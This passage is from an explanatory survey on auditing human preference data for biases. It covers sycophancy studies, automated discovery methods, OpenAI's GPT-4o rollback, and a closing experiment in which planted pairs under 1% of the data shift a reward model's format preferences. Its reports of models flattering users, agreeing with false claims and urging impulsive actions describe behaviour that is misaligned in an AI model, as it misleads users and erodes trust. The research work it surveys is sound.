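Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favored a related feature, "expresses a critical stance and emphasizes negative consequences", while Community Alignment annotators disfavored it. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing without critique raised a response's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, with length held constant. Part of the contrast may arise because the Reddit labels come from readers voting on replies to someone else's post, while Community Alignment annotators were often judging answers to their own prompts.

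Movva and colleagues call the feature for critical responses anti-sycophantic, but it describes a response's tone, not whether the response agrees with the user. If a user complains about a landlord, a response that attacks the landlord is critical but agrees with the user. An auditor would have to read the prompts to find out whether Community Alignment annotators disliked having their own views challenged or just preferred cheerful advice.

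### The first large audit

Sharma and colleagues published their audit, which includes the user's message, two years before WIMHF. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 brainstormed possible features, and the researchers grouped similar ones into a list of about two dozen, including truthfulness, politeness and assertiveness. GPT-4 then read each conversation and marked which response, if either, showed more of each feature. Two of the features were agreement with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and agreement with those the user had implied.

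A Bayesian logistic regression then predicted the annotators' choices from these marks:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is GPT-4's mark for one feature (+1 for response A, −1 for B, 0 for neither), and each α is that feature's weight. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior belief about the weights and updates it using the data. The prior was that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

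The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on 1,000 held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the short list of features captured nearly as much of the pattern in the labels.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though assertiveness was more predictive in some robustness checks. For these checks, Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried removing individual features. They report the combined effect of the two agreement features because their separate effects were hard to tell apart.

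The effects were small, with no single feature changing a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. The audit therefore found that annotators rewarded both agreement and accuracy, but it did not show that they generally preferred flattery to the truth.

The agreement feature is also broader than sycophancy. For example, a response that gives vegetarian recipes to a user who asked for them matches the user's preferences, but it isn't sycophantic. Including truthfulness in the regression helps to separate agreement from correctness, but only when GPT-4 correctly judged which response was true. Where GPT-4 missed a factual error, part of the annotators' preference for accuracy could appear as a preference for agreement, because users are often right.

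### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user is wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun is yellow when viewed from space, and prepared three kinds of response to each. One briefly corrected the user, one corrected the user and explained why, and one argued for the misconception. To make the third kind persuasive, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

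The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the brief correction 95% of the time. That is weak evidence that it rewarded agreement, because the sycophantic response was also much more developed. The reward model usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

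Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic response with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no opinion of their own to protect. Their errors are better evidence that people can't always recognize a well-written falsehood than that they enjoy agreement. An audit of real labels can't easily separate these two causes, which call for different remedies. Fact-checking tools may help annotators who lack knowledge, but they won't help much if annotators like being agreed with.

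### Separating valid claims from invalid ones

In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues study social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image too much. They compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets, mostly PRISM. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language. The two groups showed no detectable difference in whether they accepted the user's framing of the problem, the measure closest to leaving a false assumption uncorrected. A preference for validation isn't necessarily a bias, since comforting someone after a bereavement is a good response.

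*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) checks whether a response's agreement with the user was appropriate. An LLM rater first labels the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable or one of three other types. It then grades each response from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, an explicit endorsement. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, and the rater's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched their majority judgment on 92% of the responses.

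They report a margin: the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Zero means no preference. This selection gives margins in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
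| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often occurs where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF's results on moral claims fairly well, since the margin is much smaller when the claim is invalid, but it doesn't fit Chatbot Arena's, where invalid moral claims have the largest margin in the table. An auditor looking only at the overall margins would have judged these two datasets about equally safe.

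The Chatbot Arena result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The researchers report every category with more than 100 pairs, and in categories close to that minimum, chance alone typically moves the margin by several points. The margins also don't control for response length or for which model wrote each response.

Annotators' tastes may not be the only reason for Community Alignment's small margin. The two responses were equally agreeable in 69.8% of its pairs, compared with 39.6% in HH-RLHF, so most of its labels provide no evidence about whether annotators favor agreement. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, so an independent replication would be useful.

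A single score for agreement can also be too crude. In one example that the researchers used to check the rater, a user plans to ruin a landlord's ratings with fake accounts because the landlord ignored black mold for six months and the user's daughter became ill. A good response sympathizes with the user's justified anger but challenges the plan, so the auditor has to grade agreement with each separately.

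### When AI annotators reward agreement

Written instructions against sycophancy don't guarantee labels that discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria, of which they used 89. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate responses on these criteria and separately ranked the same responses, guided by the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each model's rankings.

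The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma's rankings. It was near zero for Qwen's and negative for GPT-OSS's, so only one of the three AI annotators showed this fault. The positive weight may also reflect some other quality that accompanied sycophancy.

To score sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues had the grader compare the response with fresh responses to a version of the prompt that omits the user's opinion, and score whether the substance changed, rather than judge the response alone. This adapts the reversal test to single responses and accounts for cases where the model would have agreed with the user anyway. Some of the change may still be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

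Sycophancy has its own weight in this reward, so the researchers could replace the fitted weight with a penalty. They then picked the highest-scoring response to each training prompt and fine-tuned the models on those responses. To measure the effect, they had each model rate the same text on a five-point scale for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although training used only poems and math solutions. Some of the gap remained, which the researchers attribute partly to imprecise grading.

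They also tried a more general remedy that doesn't require finding each fault first. When fitting the reward, they constrained the weight of every desirable criterion to be zero or more and the weight of every undesirable one to be zero or less. The rankings still determine how much each criterion matters, but they can't make an undesirable criterion raise the reward. The results were similar. If the constraint only moves sycophancy's weight from positive to zero, sycophancy no longer raises the reward but doesn't lower it either, and the fit can shift some of the preference to related criteria such as warmth.

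### Biased labels and amplification in training

The labels, the reward model trained on them, and the language model trained with that reward model can each favor agreement with the user to a different degree, so a sycophantic language model doesn't prove that the labels favor agreement.

In the invented table, a reward model that always favored the correct response would match 760 of the 1,000 labels. One that always favored agreement would match 720, because most users were right. Their accuracy differs by only four percentage points, but only the first would favor the correct response when the user is mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement itself.

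Shapira and colleagues describe what happens next. In the standard formulation, training changes the probability of each response from π_base to

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y))

where r is the reward and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a language model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before training. If its reward model has learned the correct pattern from the table, agreeing with a mistaken user scores 0.41 points lower than correcting them. If the reward model has learned only to favor agreement, agreeing scores ln(720/280) = 0.94 points higher. Assuming for simplicity that all agreeing responses get the same score, and so do all corrections, the model will agree with false claims this often:

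| Strength of training | Reward model learned the correct pattern | Reward model learned only agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 22% | 52% |
| β = 4 | 8% | 95% |

Both columns start from the same labels, and in those labels annotators usually preferred to see a mistaken user corrected.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, false agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(βr) than corrections do. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average scores. When β is large, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase false agreement even if corrections score higher on average. They also show that the change is small when the model almost never agrees with the false claim before training, since there are few such responses to reinforce.

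Results from real training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake. But repeated mistakes and biased feedback both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In the misconception test, choosing the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic left about 75% of answers sycophantic on the hardest items. A perfect judge of truth would have left about 25%.

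AI feedback can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions and on a version that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the original instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite versions. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

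Some sycophancy appears before preference training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open model families after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

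This is good evidence that fixing preference labels alone won't remove sycophancy from these models. It is weaker evidence that the labels are sound, because a neutral or mildly biased dataset would leave an already sycophantic model mostly unchanged. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about Claude 2, which was sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out. The example answers may also reflect preferences from elsewhere, because developers often take them from existing models, which have usually had preference training themselves.

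### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

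The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

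An invented example shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose flattery scores −0.5 on the primary signal and +1.5 on user ratings. With all the weight on the primary signal, flattery lowers the reward by 0.5. If 30% of the weight moves to user ratings, flattery changes the reward by 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.5 = +0.1, so the model is now rewarded for it. An audit of the primary signal alone would miss this problem.

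Along with the ratings, the update included changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem in combination. The company gives no figures that separate their effects. Thumbs ratings also differ from the preference labels in the rest of this audit because each one applies to a single response, with no rejected alternative for comparison.

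OpenAI's checks before release had two gaps. Results on its standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged this trial partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so if users tend to reward agreement, the trial had the same bias as the new training signal and was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

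## How far automated discovery can be trusted

An automated search returns a list of feature descriptions, such as "avoids hedging", with an estimate of how strongly the annotators preferred each feature. Before acting on the list, an auditor needs to know whether those preferences are real, what the search missed, whether the descriptions match what the statistics measured, and whether a second search would return the same list. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

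### Whether the reported preferences are real

Movva and colleagues compared their own method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI in the table). They took the ten strongest preferences each method found on each of five datasets, for a total of 50 per method. A regression then predicted the annotators' choices from one method's ten features and the difference in length between the two responses. They counted the features with statistically significant weights, so a feature that repeated another would usually not count. A joint regression included both methods' features.

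| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| **Total of 50** | **43** | **28** | **34** | **21** |

WIMHF did better overall but worse in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose responses often differ in whether they fulfill a harmful request. A few broad rules about harm may cover most of what those annotators cared about.

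The comparison also favors WIMHF because the regression used the numerical values of WIMHF's features, but only an LLM rater's marks for the rules from Inverse Constitutional AI. It therefore tested the wording of Inverse Constitutional AI's rules but not the wording of WIMHF's hypotheses. Suppose annotators respond to a WIMHF feature, and a rater's marks for its description have a correlation of 0.33 with the feature's values, the average fidelity given earlier. A regression on the marks would then need roughly 1/0.33² ≈ 9 times as many pairs to provide equally strong evidence. Movva and colleagues also don't say whether the regressions used pairs held out from both searches.

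Wang and colleagues' first attempts to find reward model biases with sparse autoencoders were less successful than asking a language model for hypotheses. They give no figures for the comparison and think the autoencoder approach deserves more study.

Their main results better show how many findings survive on new data, since only ten of the 17 candidates passed the final test. That test was stricter than the previous one, so some of the seven that failed may reflect real but weak preferences. An auditor should still expect a list of findings chosen on one sample to shrink on another.

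Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a preference. In Community Alignment, the largest dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, 29 of 31 features were significant, including at least four that changed the win rate by three percentage points or less. In LMArena, only 7 of 22 were significant, and at least three of the others had effects of five points or more. The regression also does not account for which annotator supplied each label, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

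### What the searches miss

Nobody has a complete list of the biases in a real dataset, so researchers have to plant some themselves to measure recall, the share of biases that a search finds.

Wang and colleagues planted three features: opening a response with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. They took the scores from an ordinary reward model and made two versions, one standing in for the reward model under audit and the other for the judge. When a response had the planted feature, they added a fixed amount to the first score and subtracted it from the second. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate everything else that affects them. Then they checked whether the language model that generates hypotheses would propose the planted feature.

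The language model could propose the planted feature even when its effect was very small compared with the noise. Recall depended much more on how common the feature was in the sampled responses than on the size of its effect. It was highest when many responses had the feature and many did not, and it fell as the feature became very rare or very common. To see why, suppose the language model is given four answers to each prompt. If half of all answers have the feature, about 88% of these groups will contain answers both with and without it, compared with only 19% if 5% of answers have it.

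The success with small effects is only partly reassuring, because a language model that proposes a feature the scores barely reflect may simply be listing whatever visibly varies. Later tests can remove the wrong guesses, but the search would probably miss more of the features that are harder to see than headers and lists. The recall estimates are also imprecise. Each rests on ten trials, and seven successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias, but they think it did miss others, since it produced candidates in only 7 of 20 topics.

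Another way to look for gaps is to ask how much of the pattern in the labels the discovered features explain. Movva and colleagues compare WIMHF's features with a reward model trained on the same labels:

share of signal = (AUC of features − 0.5) / (AUC of reward model − 0.5)

On average, the features recover 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, with 93% on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and 30% on HH-RLHF. Like the comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI, this calculation uses the features' numerical values, so it shows what the features capture but not how much of that their descriptions convey. The reward model is a sensible benchmark only when data is plentiful. When Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI on small samples, a fine-tuned reward model reproduced the labels less well than a constitution did.

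Much of what WIMHF misses on HH-RLHF may be easy to put into words, although Movva and colleagues suggest that such datasets are harder to explain with simple rules. In the audit by Sharma and colleagues, described in the previous section, two dozen features predicted choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF almost as well as a large reward model did. The two audits used different subsets, measures and reward models, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is wide. Sharma and colleagues' features included qualities such as truthfulness, which WIMHF's response embeddings probably don't capture well.

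A high share of signal doesn't rule out a serious bias either. Suppose only 1% of pairs differ in flattery, but annotators choose the more flattering response in 90% of those pairs. Features that missed flattery would lose at most 1% × (90% − 50%) = 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

Researchers can sometimes find a bias easily once they suspect it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores for paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and found that the models frequently scored the latter higher. None of the 160 descriptions that Movva and colleagues list for their seven datasets names a dialect. Language models probably write in African American Language too rarely for most preference pairs to differ in it, and recall is poor for such rare features. The *Rejected Dialects* result concerns reward models and doesn't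 establish what annotators preferred, but it does mean that an auditor should test known risks to particular groups directly, even when an open-ended search finds nothing.

### Whether the words match the measurements

Community Alignment includes written explanations for some of the annotators' choices, which WIMHF doesn't use. Movva and colleagues had a language model check, for 5,000 pairs, whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked for four random inactive features instead.

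The high match rate for random features shows that some descriptions are broad enough to match almost anything. If active features also match by chance a third of the time, about 41% of explanations have a genuine match, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 ≈ 0.604.

In one match, an annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the feature concerned lists. In one failure, an annotator liked a restaurant's locally sourced ingredients, but the feature concerned cultural or international framing. The language model was told to ignore direction, so "does not discuss AI" would match an explanation that praised a discussion of AI. The result is therefore evidence that many features concern something annotators noticed, but it does not test whether WIMHF gets the direction of the preference right.

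Movva and colleagues also ran what they call a basic "sniff test", asking three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features that predicted choices. A majority found each of the 47 descriptions clear and 41 of them helpful for understanding what people prefer. But the raters saw no deliberately wrong descriptions for comparison. A wrong description can be clear, so these ratings don't show that the descriptions fit their features.

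Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, made a more direct check of LLM raters. Their tool measures 40 preset traits, such as politeness, and can also generate new ones. Two of the researchers marked ten traits in 101 Chatbot Arena comparisons without seeing the LLM raters' answers. For each trait, they decided whether it applied and, if so, which response showed it more. This selection gives the share of cases in which both sides picked the same response:

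| Trait | The two people | People and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 89% | 95% |
| more structured formatting | 92% | 89% |
| more confident statements | 67% | 84% |
| more factually correct | 90% | 64% |

Chance would give 50%. The last column excludes pairs on which the two people disagreed, so its figures can be higher than theirs.

Length and layout are easy to rate. Confidence is harder, and the two human raters barely agreed even on when it applied (Cohen's kappa of 0.10). The raters mostly agreed on factual correctness, but Gemini did little better than chance on it.

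Requiring three unanimous votes from Gemini raised its agreement with people on factual correctness to 78%, and switching to GPT-5-mini under the same rule raised it to 96%. The researchers still used single Gemini votes for their main results because the alternatives cost more. These percentages are only rough, because there were few comparisons and two of the researchers were the human raters.

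Errors in judging accuracy are especially harmful because an audit often needs to separate a preference for accurate responses from a preference for confident or detailed ones. In the Feedback Forensics results, responses that Gemini marked as more factually correct also tended to be marked as more structured, verbose and confident. These traits may actually occur together, but Findeis and colleagues warn that Gemini's own biases may exaggerate the correlation.

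An LLM rater that shares the annotators' bias can hide it. Suppose each of 400 pairs contains two equally accurate responses, one of which sounds more confident. Annotators choose the confident response in 65% of pairs, and the rater mistakenly marks it as more accurate in 80%. If the rater's errors are otherwise unrelated to the annotators' choices, the rater marks the chosen response as more accurate in 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of pairs. The audit would then report that annotators tend to choose the more accurate response, when they were actually favoring the confident one.

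More pairs would only make the false result look more certain, and asking the same rater again would mostly repeat the error. The auditor can expose the error with pairs that have known answers, such as a hesitant correct response and a confident wrong one. A rater from another company also helps if its errors are different. Findeis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to test whether Gemini rates responses from Gemini models differently. They checked whether the two raters disagreed more about responses from either rater's own family than about responses from GPT models. They found some extra disagreement, but not enough to change their conclusions about how models differ.

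### Whether a second run would agree

These papers contain good evidence that measurements of a fixed hypothesis are repeatable, but little evidence that a new search would find the same hypotheses.

Feedback Forensics measures each trait's strength as relevance × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is the ranking score from Inverse Constitutional AI divided by the number of pairs. Findeis and colleagues applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 comparisons. They split the experts' labels into two sets that each covered every comparison, and did the same for the non-experts. No trait's strength differed by more than 0.02 between the two expert sets or between the two non-expert sets. For a trait that applies to every pair, a difference of 0.02 equals one percentage point of accuracy.

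The type of annotator mattered more. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 when GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may follow simpler rules. An AI annotator's choices may also fit the traits better because another language model marked the traits.

There is much less evidence on whether discovery gives the same results when repeated. Findeis and colleagues report averages over six runs of Inverse Constitutional AI, but these measure how well the constitutions reproduce the labels, not whether the runs found the same rules. Only some of the constitutions from the original AlpacaEval labels included a rule favoring verbose or redundant responses. Each run also used a different random sample of pairs, so differences between the lists could come from the data as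 well as the search. Movva and colleagues repeated WIMHF with a different embedding model on one dataset and got the doubtful matches described earlier. Wang and colleagues ran each version of their search once, and another run might never have sampled the typo that led to the triple-space finding. Results also vary with the generation prompt and the rater, as earlier sections described.

Two runs can return different lists of hypotheses without either being wrong, because several lists may fit the same labels. Suppose an auditor has 400 pairs and two hypotheses, that annotators prefer confident responses and that they prefer shorter sentences. The hypotheses favor the same response in 360 pairs, and annotators chose that response in 218 of them. In the 40 pairs where the hypotheses conflict, annotators chose the confident response 22 times and the one with shorter sentences 18 times. The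 confidence hypothesis therefore predicts the annotators' choice in 240 pairs (60%) and the sentence hypothesis in 236 (59%).

Only the 40 pairs on which the two hypotheses conflict help to decide between them, and a 22 to 18 split could easily arise by chance. Even if annotators really choose the confident response in 55% of such pairs, a new sample of the same size would rank shorter sentences first about a fifth of the time. If each of five places on a list has two candidates this similar, 32 lists fit the labels about equally well.

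Different explanations can fit the same preference data equally well. Findeis and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They warn that it is particularly dangerous when an audit explains a demographic group's preferences, because someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice. In one example, they used 30 pairs to explain why people born in one region favored a particular model. The resulting constitutions suggested that this group liked concise answers, but other explanations could fit the 30 choices just as well.

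The auditor can separate two overlapping hypotheses by collecting more pairs on which they conflict. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 200 conflicting pairs, which in this example would mean collecting about 2,000 ordinary pairs. Counterfactual pairs are more efficient because an editor can change confidence without changing sentence length.

The auditor can measure how stable a search is by running it twice, with a different seed and a separate half of the search data each time. Wording doesn't reliably show whether two hypotheses match, so an LLM rater should mark the same few hundred preference pairs for every hypothesis from both runs. Two hypotheses describe much the same feature if their marks are strongly correlated.

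The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many real preferences both runs missed, based on a method ecologists use to count animals. If each run finds 20 real preferences and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The two runs together found 30, so about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher, because obvious preferences tend to appear in every run and both searches miss the same kinds of preferences.

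### Common failures and how to expose them

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis predicts choices during the search but not on new pairs | The search tried many hypotheses on the same data | Test it on conversations that the search never used |
| A preference is significant but changes few choices | The dataset is very large | Report the win-rate change and its uncertainty |
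| A preference disappears when a few annotators are left out | Prolific annotators supplied most of the evidence | Repeat the estimate on random samples of annotators, not of labels, and see how much it varies |
| Annotators appear to reward accuracy, and the "accurate" responses are also longer and more confident | The LLM rater shares the annotators' bias | Give the rater confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones |
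| Two similar descriptions give opposite results | The rater interprets the wording differently from the auditor | Read pairs that the rater marked differently for each description |
| Many traits rise and fall together | The rater marked them all in one prompt, and one answer influenced the next | Rate a sample of pairs one trait at a time |
| The search finds no sign of a suspected bias | The paired responses rarely differ in that feature | Count how often they differ, then test edited pairs |
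| A reward model predicts choices much better than the features do | The features omit the prompt, correctness or rare differences | Read pairs that only the reward model predicts correctly |
| A second run returns a different list | Several features overlap, or the sample is small | Compare the hypotheses on pairs where they conflict |

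## Deciding what counts as a bias and correcting the data

The 34-point penalty for emphasizing sustainability, described earlier, is the largest for any subject in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues attribute it to the emphasis being irrelevant. The right remedy depends on whether this explanation is correct, because a developer might decide to override annotators who simply disliked environmental advice.

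### Testing the explanation for the sustainability penalty

Irrelevance could explain the rejection in most of the published examples. One is the request for formal outfits described earlier. In another, a beginner wanted help building a website, and the rejected response opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. Irrelevance fits a third example less well. Someone asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response named environmental concerns such as emissions from commuting. That answers the question, although the chosen response's point about work-life balance probably answers it better.

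Other results from the same dataset give stronger support. Responses won less often when they emphasized community ties (by 20 points), technological solutions (19 points) or economic matters (14 points). Few people object to all of these subjects, but anyone who wants a direct answer may reject a response that digresses into them. The regression controlled only for length, so part of the sustainability penalty may be due to a broader feature. Giving practical suggestions instead of social or philosophical critique raised a response's chance of winning by 36 points.

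Attitudes to the environment may still matter. The size of the penalty differed significantly with annotators' politics and country, though Movva and colleagues' table gives only p-values for these differences, not their directions.

An auditor could test the explanation in two ways. An LLM rater can mark the prompts for which sustainability is relevant, such as a request for low-waste packaging, and the auditor can repeat the regression on only those prompts. If irrelevance is the cause, the penalty should mostly disappear. The auditor can also edit responses to add a different unrequested subject, such as local history, and see whether people penalize it as much as sustainability.

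If irrelevance is the cause, the annotators made no mistake, because they chose the responses that answered the question. A reward model trained on their labels could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere if the dataset has few pairs in which the subject is relevant. The developer needs to add more of those pairs. Reversing the existing labels would make the problem worse, because it would reward the lecture about renting an outfit.

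### Shared and divided preferences

An average preference can hide disagreement. A moderate average penalty could mean that everyone mildly dislikes a feature, or that most people strongly dislike it and some like it. To tell these apart, Movva and colleagues give each annotator *a* a separate slope:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ), where βₐ ~ N(β, τ²)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and α and γ are constants shared by all annotators. The slopes follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means annotators disagree. The researchers first fit a regression for each annotator, then combine the results using a method that accounts for the noise in each annotator's estimate. Without this adjustment, annotators with few labels would make opinion look more divided than it is.

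This selection is from Community Alignment. The 18% is Movva and colleagues' estimate, and the other percentages follow from the rounded means and spreads:

| Feature | Mean slope β | Spread τ | Annotators who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |
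| does not discuss food | +0.02 | 0.07 | about 39% |

Layout is by far the most divided preference. If two responses are otherwise equal but one is more paragraph-like by one standard deviation of the feature, an annotator with the average slope chooses that one 41% of the time. Annotators with slopes one standard deviation below and above the average choose it 31% and 51% of the time. The last row shows why an auditor needs the size of the slopes as well as the share of people on each side, because annotators divide over food but it has little effect on almost anyone's choices.

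The 18% is an estimate from the fitted curve, not a count of people. If annotators fall into two distinct groups, a single bell curve will describe them badly. The method also needs many labels from each person. Movva and colleagues checked its stability using annotators with at least 200 labels, and two random halves of those annotators gave similar rankings of the features that divide people. Annotators who label that much may not be typical.

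Even a measurable slope may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without holding a genuine opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. An auditor can split each annotator's labels by date and check whether the slope persists.

Personalization suits harmless preferences on which annotators disagree. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the slope for paragraphs, using up to 16 conversations per annotator, and improved the prediction of that person's other choices by up to 1.1% in AUC. When they had only a few conversations, choosing those whose responses differed most in layout worked better than choosing at random. The gain is small, but it accommodates people who like paragraphs without imposing them on everyone else. They left out political preferences because personalizing those could create echo chambers.

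### Who should decide

Someone still has to decide which preferences a model should learn. The argument for letting developers decide is that they wrote the criterion, are responsible for the product and can see problems that no single annotator sees. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI. They fitted written grading criteria to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew the company's policies. The criteria for the ordinary-user model rewarded concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" and accepting the user's premise. Those for the expert model put more weight on accuracy and penalized invented details. However, the two groups judged different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the difference.

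Developers' defaults are not neutral either. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the values in the participants' preferred responses with the values in responses from 21 language models. The models' English responses covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

Annotators can correct a misreading of their choices. About 44% of Community Alignment's annotations come with a written explanation, and an auditor could use a few hundred remarks about missing the point to test the irrelevance interpretation with little effort. But people also defend choices they never made, as Wu found by swapping responses, and annotators usually have no mandate to speak for anyone else.

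Users and other people the model affects have the strongest claim to decide what counts as a bias, because they live with the result. But users' votes alone are not enough. LMArena's voters are users, and they penalized refusals even of harmful requests, while people whom the resulting content might hurt had no vote.

It is reasonable to let users control layout and tone, to settle factual disputes by checking the facts, and to involve affected people from outside the company when a preference could harm others. In practice the developer makes the final decision, so it should publish the intended criterion before it sees the audit. Otherwise it can call any inconvenient preference a bias.

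### How much a small bias matters

An auditor might be tempted to ignore a bias that affects fewer than 1% of labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how far such a small share can shift a reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair containing the format under study, either lists or bold text. They then took new responses containing that format, made copies without it, and added these pairs with the formatted version labeled as preferred. After training, they gave the reward model 200 test pairs that differed only in the format:

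| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The last row represents at most about 500 pairs. By contrast, Wu's random swaps of 10% of labels barely lowered accuracy. Random errors largely cancel out, while these pairs all skew the data in the same direction.

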